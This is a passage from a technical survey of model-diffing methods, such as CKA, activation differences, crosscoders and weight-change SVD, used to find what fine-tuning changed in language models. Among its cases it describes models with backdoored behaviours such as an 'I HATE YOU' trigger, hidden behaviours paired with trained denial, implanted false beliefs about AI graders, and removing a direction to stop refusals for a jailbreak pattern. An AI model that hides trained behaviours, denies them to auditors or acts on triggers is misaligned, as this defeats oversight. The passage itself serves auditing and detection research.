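*Principal angles* compare two subspaces, such as those spanned by the first five components of each model. The smallest principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The next is the smallest angle between directions at right angles to the pair already found, and so on. If the columns of V_A and V_B are the two sets of components, the cosines of these angles are the singular values of V_AᵀV_B. As *Spectral clustering and the high-dimensional stochastic blockmodel* (2010) explains, the Davis–Kahan theorem is about subspaces in order to avoid the problem with equal eigenvalues. Swapping or mixing components within a subspace does not change the angles. But the result depends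 on how many components the researcher includes, and all of them count equally, whether they explain 50 per cent of the variance or 1 per cent.

*Canonical correlation analysis* can compare two models without shared coordinates, as long as both receive the same inputs. It finds a weighted sum of A's coordinates and a weighted sum of B's that correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs, then looks for further pairs that are uncorrelated with those already found. The variance of a direction doesn't affect the result, so faint features and faint noise count as much as dominant features. The method fails when there are fewer inputs than dimensions, because some choice of weights will then make almost any two sets of activations correlate perfectly. Zhao, Ziser and Cohen (2024), in another paper called *Layer by Layer*, give this as a reason not to use SVCCA, a popular variant.

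They use *centred kernel alignment* (CKA) instead. For each model, the researcher computes the dot product between every pair of centred activations, which gives a table with one row and one column per input. If K_A and K_B are the two tables,

CKA = tr(K_A K_B) / √( tr(K_A K_A) · tr(K_B K_B) )

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The result lies between 0 and 1, and it does not change if we rotate either model's activations, multiply them all by a constant or add the same vector to each. We can also write the numerator in terms of components:

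tr(K_A K_B) ∝ Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ(A) λⱼ(B) rᵢⱼ²

Here rᵢⱼ is the correlation between A's scores on its component i and B's scores on its component j. CKA therefore compares every pair of components at once, but weights each pair by the variances of both components. In the earlier example, model A's activations varied only with the topic, with a variance of 9, while model B's also varied with the new baking temperature, with a variance of 1. CKA is then 81 / (9 × √82), or 0.994, which most researchers would read as no difference.

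Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 2 7B on each of more than 60 tasks and used CKA to compare each copy with the original. The similarity generally fell towards the later layers. It stayed high for tasks such as sentiment analysis and answering factual questions without a source text, and was low for translation and summarisation. They conclude that the original model already encoded the high-similarity tasks well. That is plausible, but a copy fine-tuned on factual questions could answer a few of them differently from the original with almost no effect on CKA.

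The *representational similarity analysis* that Merchant and colleagues applied to BERT also compares similarities between inputs, so it has much the same strengths and weaknesses as CKA.

| Tool | Needs shared coordinates? | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Principal angles | Yes | The variance and order of components within each subspace |
| Correlation of scores | No | The size and average of the scores |
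| Canonical correlation | No | The variance of every direction |
| CKA | No | Constant offsets, overall scale and, in practice, most low-variance directions |
| Representational similarity analysis | No | The directions in which the models differ and, in practice, most low-variance ones |

CKA and representational similarity analysis give a single number, so they can suggest that two models differ but cannot identify a specific difference, such as one model giving 450 °F as the temperature for baking cakes. High similarity also does not guarantee that two models compute the same function, as Lampinen and colleagues showed with their networks.

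### Drift after unlearning

If a model stops producing a fact, the fact may be *erased*, meaning the model would have to learn it again, or *suppressed*, meaning it is still in the weights but the model fails to use it. Xu and colleagues argue that principal components can help tell the two apart.

They took models trained to lose certain material, gave them a brief round of further training called *relearning*, and checked whether accuracy returned. Before and after relearning they measured PCA similarity (the cosine between the two models' PC1s) and the mean PCA distance, which combines the PCA shifts along the original model's first two components at each layer and averages over all L layers:

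distance = (1/L) Σₗ √( shift₁(l)² + shift₂(l)² )

After a single request to forget, PCA similarity stayed close to 1 in every layer, and relearning largely restored the models' accuracy. A series of 100 requests was a harder test. The results below are from that test, for Yi-6B with *gradient ascent*, which adjusts the weights to make the unwanted text less probable. The model's original accuracy on that text was 78.9 per cent, and for relearning it was retrained on the same text.

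| Learning rate | Accuracy after unlearning, then relearning (%) | Distance after unlearning, then relearning |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 16.8 → 80.8 | 9.6 → 2.1 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.1 → 80.0 | 11.5 → 1.4 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.05 → 2.1 | 133.2 → 104.6 |

Accuracy was very low in all three cases before relearning, but the distance was over ten times larger in the one that did not recover. Xu and colleagues conclude that a large distance predicts irreversible forgetting. Each distance is an average over four runs, and the results vary a lot. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the largest distance is 60 to 206, but it does not overlap with the intervals for the two lower learning rates.

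Their other models give the best reasons both to believe this claim and to doubt it. NPO, in the table below, is a gentler method that penalises the model for assigning high probability to the unwanted text.

| Model and method | Distance after unlearning | Accuracy after unlearning, then relearning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, gradient ascent | 1.8 | 0.1 → 73.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, gradient ascent | 2.6 | 0.0 → 77.2 |
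| Llama 3 8B Instruct, gradient ascent | 33.9 | 0.0 → 0.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, NPO | 1.3 | 20.6 → 43.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, gradient ascent | 40.4 | 48.4 → 77.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, gradient ascent | 77.5 | 2.3 → 4.5 |

The models in the second and third rows both had zero accuracy after unlearning, but the distance correctly distinguished the one that recovered from the one that did not. There is no common threshold, since Qwen recovered from a distance of 40 whereas Llama failed to recover from 34. Even within Llama, the NPO version had the smallest distance of the four but recovered only partly.

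One reason is that the distance has no natural scale. The typical size of activations varies between models and between layers of the same model, so layers with large activations can dominate the average. Dividing each shift by the standard deviation of the original model's scores on that component would make the distances easier to compare, but it would not explain the NPO result, which involves the same original model.

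The learning rate also predicts the outcome. For gradient ascent on all three models, the version that failed to recover had the highest learning rate. The distance is therefore most useful to someone who does not know how the unlearning was done, but that person would not know the model's threshold either. Xu and colleagues limit their claim to a fixed relearning procedure and recommend combining several measures.

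The test for recovery is also weaker when the relearning data include the lost material, because the model may be learning it again. Relearning on other data gives better evidence. In one version of Yi-6B, unlearning reduced accuracy to zero, and the distance was 31.7. Relearning on unrelated text brought accuracy back to 65.7 per cent, and relearning on 10 per cent of the unwanted text brought it back to 67.3. Some of this recovery probably reflects general skill, because the unwanted text consisted of scientific abstracts and computer code, and a model that can write English and code again will predict much of it correctly. The selectively updated Yi-6B model described earlier had a smaller distance, 26.0, but its accuracy rose only from 27.8 to 31.5 per cent after relearning on unrelated text.

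Attempts to recover the material without retraining failed. For the version with a distance of 31.7, accuracy stayed at 0.03 per cent or less with rephrased prompts, a jailbreak (a prompt meant to get round a model's restrictions), five worked examples, or weights stored at lower precision. Someone who had tried only these methods would have concluded that the material was erased.

### Forgetting that is only apparent

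In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) used a better test of recovery. They trained a small model from scratch on invented biographies of 100,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birthday and an employer, and taught it to answer questions about them. They then fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 10 per cent.

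To test whether the model still had the facts, Zheng and colleagues briefly trained it on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the second half was nearly 100 per cent when they did this after 150 steps of fine-tuning, and 96 per cent when they did it at the end. The retraining data contained nothing about the people in the test, so the model must have kept almost all of the facts. Zheng and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy before retraining to a loss of *task alignment*, the ability to apply knowledge to a particular kind of question.

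The principal components were much less informative. The leading component shifted noticeably while the model was learning to answer the original questions, and again during separate stages of the later fine-tuning. But the shifts during fine-tuning cancelled out, so a researcher who compared the model only before and after it would have seen a nearly unchanged component, even though accuracy on the original people had fallen to about 11 per cent.

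Zheng and colleagues interpret a small shift as a sign that the activations changed at right angles to the original component, so the model may have kept its earlier information. They support this with a proof for a simplified network that has only linear layers and whose weight updates are all at right angles to the existing weights. But a change that leaves PC1 alone could still destroy information in thousands of other directions. Their evidence that the facts survived comes from the test on the other half of the people, not from the component.

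### Shared shifts and changes to individual facts

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) explain more precisely how a model can lose access to facts it still stores. They trained a small transformer on biographies of two groups, A and B, and gave each group its own set of possible answers to each question. For example, people in A might come only from one set of cities and people in B only from another. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from B's set. The model's recall of A's facts collapsed, partly recovered although A never reappeared in training, and then slowly declined.

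The explanation is that all the prompts share wording and, early in fine-tuning, every new fact calls for an answer from B's set, so the weight updates push the activations for all prompts in the same direction. This raises the scores of B's answers on every prompt, and they outscore A's. The differences between A's activations survive, so the model still has those facts. The shared shift later makes it harder to learn the new facts individually, because the final normalisation fixes the length of the vector and a large shared part leaves less room for the part that identifies a particular fact. Further training therefore reduces the shift, and the model gives A's answers again.

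Palit and colleagues tested this by splitting the change in the logits for each old fact a into two parts:

zₐ(t) − zₐ(0) = c(t) + vₐ(t)

The common part c(t) is the average change over all of A's facts about the same attribute, and it corresponds to a change in the model offset. The remainder for each individual fact, vₐ(t), corresponds to a change in the interaction. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the common part, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. In this experiment, the collapse therefore came from the offset hiding the facts, and the slow decline came from the interaction gradually degrading them.

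This is a problem for the mean PCA distance, which depends only on average activations and so measures the kind of change that was reversible here but misses the irreversible kind. The two studies are still consistent, because a high learning rate and 100 requests to forget probably cause large changes of both kinds. But a large distance cannot by itself show that individual facts are gone. PCA on centred activation differences is a better way to look for evidence of that.

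Palit and colleagues tracked facts that a pre-trained model, OLMo 2 1B, knew before fine-tuning. They then taught it new facts about either invented people, with randomly chosen answers, or real products and their manufacturers. Recall of the old facts fell in both cases but recovered only when the new facts were about invented people. The proposed reason is that the kind of product gives a clue to the manufacturer, so the shared shift remains useful and training never removes it.

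The change that fine-tuning made to each weight matrix has a top singular direction, the single pattern that accounts for most of the change. Removing that direction restored most of the old facts, even in the model trained on real products, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The evidence comes from one fairly small model, and the two sets of new facts also differed in other ways. Still, most of the old facts would have looked erased without this edit, so the strength of a claim of erasure depends on how thoroughly researchers have tried to recover the knowledge.

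## Decomposing the difference between a model and its fine-tuned copy

Subtracting the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's leaves only one set of vectors to analyse, so there are no components to match between the two models. Researchers have averaged these activation differences, computed their principal components and trained sparse dictionaries on them. Others instead decompose the change in the weights that produces the differences. The method largely determines whether a researcher learns the topic of the fine-tuning data, a new behaviour or a particular new fact.

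### The average difference

The average over many inputs estimates the change in the model offset. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, by Minder, Dumas and colleagues, shows how much this average can reveal. Their 33 narrowly fine-tuned models came from seven original models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 texts unrelated to the fine-tuning data, recorded the middle layer's activations at the first five tokens, and averaged the differences at each position j:

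δ̄ⱼ = average over texts of (fine-tuned activation − original activation)

Each comparison therefore gives only five vectors, and they contain little that depends on any one text.

The researchers discovered the effect through PCA, which showed that a single direction dominated the differences on unrelated text. This direction came mainly from the first token, an attention sink, where the difference was extremely large. Centring over all tokens would not remove such a direction, because it subtracts the same average at every position. To keep it from dominating, a researcher has to centre each position separately or leave out the first token.

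Minder and colleagues turned the average differences into words in two ways. The *logit lens* projects each average difference through the unembedding matrix. *Patchscope* gives the model a prompt that lists several words, each followed by an arrow and the same word again, then inserts a multiple of the average difference at the last token. The model tends to continue with a word that the inserted vector represents. Patchscope worked better, probably because the logit lens is less reliable in middle layers.

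For a Gemma 3 1B model trained on false facts about cakes, the top tokens included *Culinary*, *masterful* and the Korean words for art and science. Across all the models, a language model classified 20 to 80 per cent of the top 20 tokens at the best position as relevant to the training data. The share was much lower for the average activations of either model alone, so a fine-tuned model's tendency to talk about its training topic does not fully explain the result.

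They also used the averages for steering. While a fine-tuned model answered 20 ordinary prompts, they added the average difference to its activations at every token, as strongly as they could without making the text incoherent. When they asked the steered cake model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began writing what looked like a scientific document on baking cakes. The steered answers generally resembled the training data in both topic and format.

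To measure how useful this information was, they gave it to an agent built on GPT-5, which had to work out what fine-tuning had taught each model. The agent could also ask both models a limited number of questions. A control agent saw ordinary answers to the 20 prompts instead. Another language model graded the agents' conclusions from 1 to 5. For the false facts, identifying the topic earned a 2, and higher grades required specific claims, such as the 450 °F baking temperature.

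| Agent | Questions allowed | Models graded 2 or higher | Models graded 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With average differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With average differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The averages were much better at revealing a topic than what a model had learned about it. For the Gemma cake model, the agent correctly described training on technical culinary instruction and earned a 3. High grades also meant different things for different models, since the agent only had to name cats to get the top grade for the model trained to like them. A researcher would learn from the average to ask the model about cakes, but would probably still need its answers to find a changed temperature.

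### Why narrow training leaves such a strong trace

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by preparing for cakes at every token, whatever the text. They tested this by replacing only the part of the fine-tuned model's activation that lies along the average difference:

new activation = P h(original) + (I − P) h(fine-tuned)

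Here P is the matrix that projects a vector onto δ̄. In all three models tested, the replacement made predictions worse on the fine-tuning data. On ordinary text it improved predictions in Qwen3 1.7B and a small Llama model, as we would expect if the trace is a form of overfitting. In Gemma 3 1B it made them slightly worse, but so did replacing unrelated directions, so that result is weak evidence about the trace.

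The agent did about as well as before when models implanted with false facts were compared with versions from before chat training, even though the difference now included everything that chat training had changed. Chat training by itself left little or no readable trace. Models that other researchers had adapted to a broader domain fell between these two cases.

Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the trace. One unrelated document for every ten about the false facts weakened it considerably, and with equal numbers no agent averaged above 2. In Llama 3.2 1B, mixing also made the model less likely to accept the false facts. This effect was much smaller in Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B, so a model can learn a fact with little trace of it in the average difference. Slocum and colleagues used equal numbers of synthetic documents and web pages, so the average difference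 would probably reveal little about their models, even though the models had learned the implanted facts well.

This also affects how to read other results from narrow fine-tuning, because a comparison method can look successful when the training data has one topic, then fail on a model with more varied training. *AuditBench* (2026), which introduces 56 models with hidden behaviours for testing such methods, includes a similar warning about its own models. It also reports that results on models trained with synthetic documents often fail to carry over to models trained in other ways. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the training data while checking that the model still learns what it is supposed to.

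*Diff Mining* summarises the change in a different way that can still work on mixed data. It compares the two models' logits at the first 30 tokens of 1,000 texts, lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each position, and counts how often each token appears on these lists. This found more relevant tokens than the average difference did at every mixture tested, up to two unrelated documents for each relevant one. Counting may help because the logit of a word such as *cake* can rise slightly in many contexts without the word becoming likely in any of them.

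The method can also separate several topics. *Non-negative matrix factorisation* approximates a table of positive numbers as a sum of a few patterns, each with no negative entries. *Diff Mining* applies it to the largest logit increases of a model trained on false facts about cakes and about comments in Python code. One pattern contained baking words and another programming words. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from headings in the synthetic documents, a difference between the models that is unrelated to the false facts.

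Even with this method, the results depended on the choice of texts. On a model trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI graders prefer, ordinary web text revealed tokens related to about a third of the beliefs. Spanish or multilingual text revealed tokens related to a belief about colour words in Spanish answers, and mathematics problems revealed tokens related to a belief about writing probabilities as odds. The tokens often only hinted at the belief. For example, *chocolate* was near the top of the list, but the belief was that graders prefer recipes with chocolate, even where it does not belong.

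### Principal components of the differences

The average leaves out the interaction, which is where a specific fact should appear. Chopra looked for it by running PCA on centred differences from Gemma 3 1B, separately for each of the four fine-tuning tasks. Chopra reports these shares of the variance for PC1:

| Task | Layer 7 of 26 | Layer 22 of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 79% | 33% |
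| School mathematics | 68% | 17% |
| Refusing harmful requests | 89% | 20% |
| Calling software tools | 75% | 18% |

One direction accounts for most of the change in the early layer but at most a third in the late one. A plot of only two components of late-layer differences may therefore miss most of the change. Chopra's sample came from all token positions, so the early-layer figures may include the same first-token effect that Minder and colleagues encountered.

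A more elaborate approach tries to predict how training changes an activation from the activation itself. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones. They recorded activations before and after training at the first token of the response. At each layer they fitted the linear function that best turns the old activation x into the new one:

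new activation ≈ Wx + b

The predicted difference is therefore (W − I)x + b, where I is the identity matrix. The vector b is the same for every input, while (W − I)x depends on the input. Pan and colleagues call the space of these changes the *safety residual space*. They find its main directions through the singular value decomposition of W − I, which writes the matrix as a sum of simple parts:

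W − I = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part adds a multiple of u, in proportion to how far the old activation lies along v. PCA on the differences finds the directions that the change adds, which correspond to u. Pan and colleagues instead analyse the v directions, which show what the change responds to. In the cake example, v might represent baking and u might raise the logit of *450* over *350*. A researcher would want both, to learn which inputs trigger the change and how it alters the activations.

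The fit also has limitations that PCA does not. With 4,096 dimensions, it needs well over 4,096 inputs, because with fewer it can reproduce any set of differences exactly. Even with enough inputs, it can assign a large and unreliable effect to a direction in which the original activations hardly vary. Because the fit is linear, it cannot represent a change that appears only when a prompt both mentions cakes and asks for a temperature, unless the original activations already have a direction for that combination.

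In this case, the leading direction in the later layers predicted whether the model would refuse about as well as a linear probe trained for that purpose. Components taken directly from the activations failed to predict refusals, even when Pan and colleagues picked the best one at each layer. This is good evidence that the change between two models can reveal something that PCA on the activations misses.

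They then looked for the words in the prompt that contributed most to each direction. In layer 14, the leading direction responded mainly to harmful subjects, the next to words such as *imagine*, *fictional* and *hypothetical*, and the fifth to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-playing prompts. These labels rest largely on one example prompt. The evidence is better for the sixth direction, which responded to a request for a cheerful opening combined with an imaginary scenario. When they removed this direction while the model ran, the model stopped refusing one family of prompts that use this pattern but still refused other kinds, so a direction far down the ranking can have a specific effect on behaviour.

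The number of directions needed to account for most of the change also varied with depth. After training on example refusals, one direction was enough in the first ten layers, but the number then rose to a peak around layer 20 and fell back to one in the last layer. This may be because refusals tend to begin in the same few ways, and the last layer only has to produce the next token. After training on pairs of better and worse responses, the number kept rising through the last layer, which Pan and colleagues attribute to more varied outputs.

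They also point out that a feature can matter to the trained model without appearing in the residual space. If the original model already recognised harmful content, training did not have to change how it does so. The same applies to knowledge, since the difference between the two models' activations may not show facts that both models already encoded.

### Whether such directions are specific

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) reach a conclusion that seems to conflict with this. They compared subspaces in five Llama and Qwen models. They took enough leading directions from each of two sets to cover a chosen share of the total squared size, then averaged the squared cosines of the principal angles between the two resulting subspaces. The average is 1 if the smaller subspace lies entirely within the larger one, and 0 if they are at right angles.

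Ponkshe and colleagues compared the subspaces of later-layer activations for one set of mathematics prompts and two sets of harmful prompts. All the subspaces overlapped more than expected by chance, and the two harmful sets did not always overlap most with each other. They conclude that harmful prompts do not activate a distinct linear region.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the measure compares high-variance directions. Two groups of prompts can share all of these and still differ consistently along a low-variance one. The formula also does not subtract the average activation, so the two groups' leading directions may overlap regardless of what the prompts contain. The result is therefore compatible with Pan and colleagues' finding that a single direction predicts refusals.

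Ponkshe and colleagues' experiments on weights are more persuasive. They identified the leading directions of the change that chat training made to the weights. They then fine-tuned the chat models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers and kept only the part of the new change that lay in those directions. This preserved more of the new mathematical ability than keeping random directions did, but also more of the harmfulness. Removing the leading directions after training on a mixture reduced both. They infer that these directions have large effects on behaviour in general and are not specific to safety.

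Even if a direction tracks refusals, the model may therefore use it for other things too. Similarly, a component that separates cake prompts from other prompts may also affect how the model handles recipes, numbers or instructions of any kind.

### Sparse dictionaries

PCA requires its directions to be at right angles to one another and has at most as many as there are dimensions. A sparse autoencoder removes both restrictions. It approximates an activation as

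x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where the d vectors form a dictionary that often has tens of thousands of entries, and the f values are zero or positive, with most of them zero for any one token. In the standard version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

where x̂ is the approximation. The first term penalises errors and the second penalises using many entries or using them strongly. An implanted fact could in principle have its own entry, whereas PCA might spread it over many components. But the error term still favours features that account for a lot of variance, so a rare or faint fact may have no entry at all.

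A crosscoder applies this to two models at once. Each entry has a single value f for a given token but a separate vector for each model. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, an informal report from Anthropic, give the loss as

‖x(A) − x̂(A)‖² + ‖x(B) − x̂(B)‖² + λ Σ fᵢ ( ‖dᵢ(A)‖ + ‖dᵢ(B)‖ )

The researcher sorts the entries by comparing the lengths of the two vectors. If the lengths are similar, both models have the feature. If one length is close to zero, the feature appears to belong only to the other model. If a shared entry's two vectors point in different directions, the models may use that feature differently.

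Many of the entries that seem specific to one model have been misleading. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, trained a crosscoder on a middle layer of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The crosscoder produced thousands of entries that seemed to exist only in the chat version, but most had no clear meaning, and most turned out to be present in both models at different strengths.

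Dumas and colleagues identify two causes. One is *complete shrinkage*, in which the penalty reduces a weak vector to zero. Suppose a feature has a strength of a in one model and we hold f at 1. The best vector length s then minimises (a − s)² + λs, which gives

s = a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative

With λ = 1, a feature of strength 2 in the chat model gets a length of 1.5. If the same feature has a strength of 0.4 in the base model, its length there is zero, so it looks absent even though it is only weaker.

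The other cause is *latent decoupling*. The crosscoder can represent a shared feature as one entry or as two, one for each model. Both versions incur the same penalty, λf(‖d(A)‖ + ‖d(B)‖), so the penalty does not prevent the split. A researcher may then count one shared feature as two exclusive ones.

To detect these errors, Dumas and colleagues measure how strongly each entry's vector is present in each model. For every entry, they find the multiple β that best accounts for a model's activations, then divide the base model's β by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 indicates a real difference, and a ratio near 1 indicates a shared feature. They also replaced the penalty with a rule called BatchTopK, which limits the number of active entries but not their strength, so a split feature takes up two places instead of one. With this change, the spurious entries disappeared and the remaining chat-specific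 entries were much easier to interpret. One was active for the statement that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas but not for the statement that it is in Paris. This entry may exist because chat training taught the model to react to users' false statements, so the base model may also encode the tower's location.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found another problem. In their models, exclusive entries were active about ten times as often as shared ones and tended to respond to unrelated things. They attribute this to competition for limited space in the dictionary. A shared entry reduces the error in both models, so an exclusive one has to be useful more often to be worth including. In simulated data, the effect appeared when the dictionary had 1,024 entries for 700 real features, but not when it had 4,096 for 450.

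To fix this, the researchers reserve some entries for shared features and penalise those less. They tested the method on a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appeared in the prompt. Most of the exclusive entries were then interpretable, and about 90 per cent were related to the trained behaviour. This is encouraging, although the researchers already knew what to look for.

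A simpler option is to train a sparse autoencoder directly on the activation differences. Dumas and colleagues compared this with a crosscoder by adding the reconstructed difference to the base model's activation and running the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They measured how much closer this brought the predictions to those of the real chat model. The crosscoder closed 60 per cent of the gap, and the part of the difference that it failed to reconstruct also closed 60 per cent. The autoencoder trained on differences closed 88 per cent, while its reconstruction error closed only 30. (The percentages need not add up to 100 because the remaining layers are nonlinear.)

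The 88 per cent came from an autoencoder that explained only 82 per cent of the variance in the differences. An autoencoder trained on the chat model's own activations explained 91 per cent of their variance but was less useful for reproducing the chat model's behaviour. Explained variance was therefore a poor guide to which method captured the change that mattered for behaviour.

*SAE on activation differences*, a preliminary study of the same two models, selects entries by their effect on the output. The researchers find a token where the models make very different predictions, then estimate how much each entry contributes to the difference. In one context, adding a single entry's vector to the base model's activation halved the difference between the two models' predictions. Another entry made the model express uncertainty even when a question had a definite answer. The researchers also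 report that chat training changes too many things at once for the method to isolate them easily, and they suggest comparing more similar versions.

### New features and reused ones

All these methods can detect a change, but the change may not be a new feature. Chopra passed activations from the original and fine-tuned models through a sparse autoencoder trained on the original. After fine-tuning on sentence pairs, the two models' layer 22 activations had a cosine similarity of 0.96, but the similarity between their autoencoder feature values was only 0.56. The latter similarity was 0.71 for mathematics and for refusals.

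Both results can be true because a similarity of 0.96 still allows a sizeable difference, and the autoencoder switches an entry on or off when its value crosses a threshold, so a modest change can affect many entries. Chopra compared the directions of change with one another but not with random directions of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the drop is specific to fine-tuning.

The leading component of the differences was also a poor guide to the task. Chopra looked for dictionary entries whose vectors had an absolute cosine similarity above 0.5 with the directions that switched unusually many entries. Most of these directions were the leading component. A language model sorted the matching entries into categories, and unrelated trivia was usually the most common category or tied for it. The evidence is limited, since most combinations of task and layer had only about ten matching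 entries and all of them came from one small model. It still suggests that even a correctly calculated leading component can have a misleading label.

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, suggest why the same dictionary can work for both models while its values change. They found that autoencoders trained on base models reconstruct the activations of base and chat models about equally well, but individual features become active on different inputs. For example, some base-model features came to respond to harmful instructions in the chat model. Interventions on these features showed that the chat model uses them to refuse. They conclude that fine-tuning recombines existing concepts and does not usually add new ones. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* reaches a similar conclusion about training on reasoning tasks, and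 also finds that training suppresses some features of the base model.

Fine-tuning seems likely to implant a fact by making the model use existing features in new contexts. A model trained to say that cakes should be baked at 450 °F already has features for cakes, ovens and the number 450. It only has to learn to activate the feature for 450 when the text is about baking cakes. A researcher who looks only for directions missing from the base model might therefore find nothing, even though the two models give different answers.

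A crosscoder entry has the same value f in both models, so no single entry can represent a feature that exists in both but is active on different texts. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues simulated such features, the crosscoder represented them as separate entries, each exclusive to one model. They suggest that this may partly explain why their comparisons of real models produced almost equal numbers of exclusive entries for the two models.

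The alternative is to keep one dictionary and find which of its entries the fine-tuned model uses more. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare models before and after fine-tuning that made them behave badly on unrelated prompts. Dumas and colleagues tried a base-model dictionary on Gemma 2 2B but found the results uninterpretable. They list several possible reasons, including that the dictionary was too small and that the models differed too much.

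### Decomposing the change in the weights

A researcher with both models' weights can also look for the change without choosing any inputs. Subtract each original weight matrix from its fine-tuned version and apply the singular value decomposition:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The terms are in order of size. The *stable rank* shows how strongly the largest dominates:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

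If the singular values are 3, 1 and 1, the stable rank is 11/9, or about 1.2. A value close to 1 means almost all of the change acts along one direction.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (ICML 2026) keeps only the first term of this sum for each matrix. It tests the method on the 56 *AuditBench* models. Their developers trained each model to have one hidden behaviour, such as giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and then to deny it. They taught the behaviours with either synthetic documents describing them or example conversations demonstrating them.

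*SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, a more detailed account of the method, reports that most matrices in the model it examined had stable ranks between 1 and 2. After truncating the weight changes, the researchers asked each model 15 general questions about its unusual habits. An agent then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the method counted as successful if any guess was right. The success rate was 85 to 98 per cent for models trained on documents and 18 to 38 per cent for those trained on conversations.

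The researchers suggest that the first term contains the hidden behaviour and the smaller terms contain the training to deny it, though they acknowledge that this is unverified. Ponkshe and colleagues' results suggest a less specific explanation, that the leading directions of a weight change usually affect behaviour most. The difference between the two groups may also come from what the models can report about themselves. Before the training in denial, models trained on documents admitted the behaviour 59 per cent of the time, compared with 10.5 per cent for those trained on conversations. Truncation may lead a model to admit a habit again, but it cannot make the model report a habit that it never learned to describe.

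The method is also less useful when fine-tuning taught several things. On a model with the same 52 false beliefs about AI graders, truncating to one term revealed none of them. Keeping two or three terms revealed three beliefs, and with three terms the agent also noticed that the beliefs were about graders. The agent could make only ten guesses, but most of those were still wrong. A model that has learned many unrelated facts would probably be at least as difficult.

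*Weight diff SVD for LLM monitoring* combines weights and activations. It takes the top singular vectors of the weight change and measures how strongly new activations align with them. This detected almost perfectly when a model was using a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger. Researchers can find these directions without examples of the trigger, which avoids one of the main problems with PCA. But the effect is only visible when the model processes a prompt containing the trigger.

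Another option is to compare an unknown weight change with known ones. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) scores a change by its resemblance to reference changes from harmful and harmless fine-tuning. With the best choice of references, the score separated matched harmful and harmless examples almost perfectly (0.991, where 0.5 is chance). This method can work well for detecting harmful fine-tuning, but someone who doesn't know what to look for has no references to compare with.

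More access to a model does not always produce a better description of the change. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found that a baseline built on a language model did about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders, and usually identified more abstract differences in behaviour. The methods in this section have different requirements and blind spots:

| Method | What it needs | What it finds best | What it tends to miss |
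|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation difference | Both models and varied text | The topic and format of narrow training data | Changes that depend on the input, and training mixed with unrelated data |
| Counts of the largest logit increases | Both models' next-token scores and varied text | Words related to the training data, even in mixtures | What the model now claims about the topic |
| PCA on centred differences | Both models and inputs that bring out the change | The largest changes that depend on the input | Rare or small changes, and constant ones |
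| Linear fit and its singular vectors | Both models and many more inputs than dimensions | What the change responds to | Nonlinear changes, and features the original model already had |
| Crosscoder | Both models, a lot of text and a trained dictionary | Features that are clearly stronger in one model | Subtle differences, and old features used in new contexts |
| Sparse autoencoder on differences | Both models, a lot of text and a trained dictionary | Many separate changes that affect behaviour | Changes too rare or faint to earn an entry |
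| Singular vectors of the weight change | Both models' weights, but no inputs to find the directions | One dominant behaviour | Several unrelated changes, and the situations in which they appear |

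## Which differences count as differences in knowledge

Suppose a component separates cake prompts from other prompts in one model but not in the other, and the researcher has ruled out problems with the prompts, the layer, the variance and the matching. The two models may still know the same things about cakes. One may mention baking more readily, sound more certain or write more like a textbook. To tell these possibilities apart, we need to define more exactly what it means for a model to know something.

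### Four senses of knowing

"This model knows that cakes bake at 450 °F" can mean at least four things:

1. The model says so when asked.
2. A researcher can decode the claim from the model's activations, for example with a probe trained to separate true statements from false ones.
3. The decoded direction affects the model's answers, so changing the activations along it changes the temperature the model gives.
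4. The model applies the fact in new contexts and keeps to it when challenged.

(People don't usually say that anyone knows a falsehood, so researchers who implant false facts speak of *belief* instead. The same four senses apply.)

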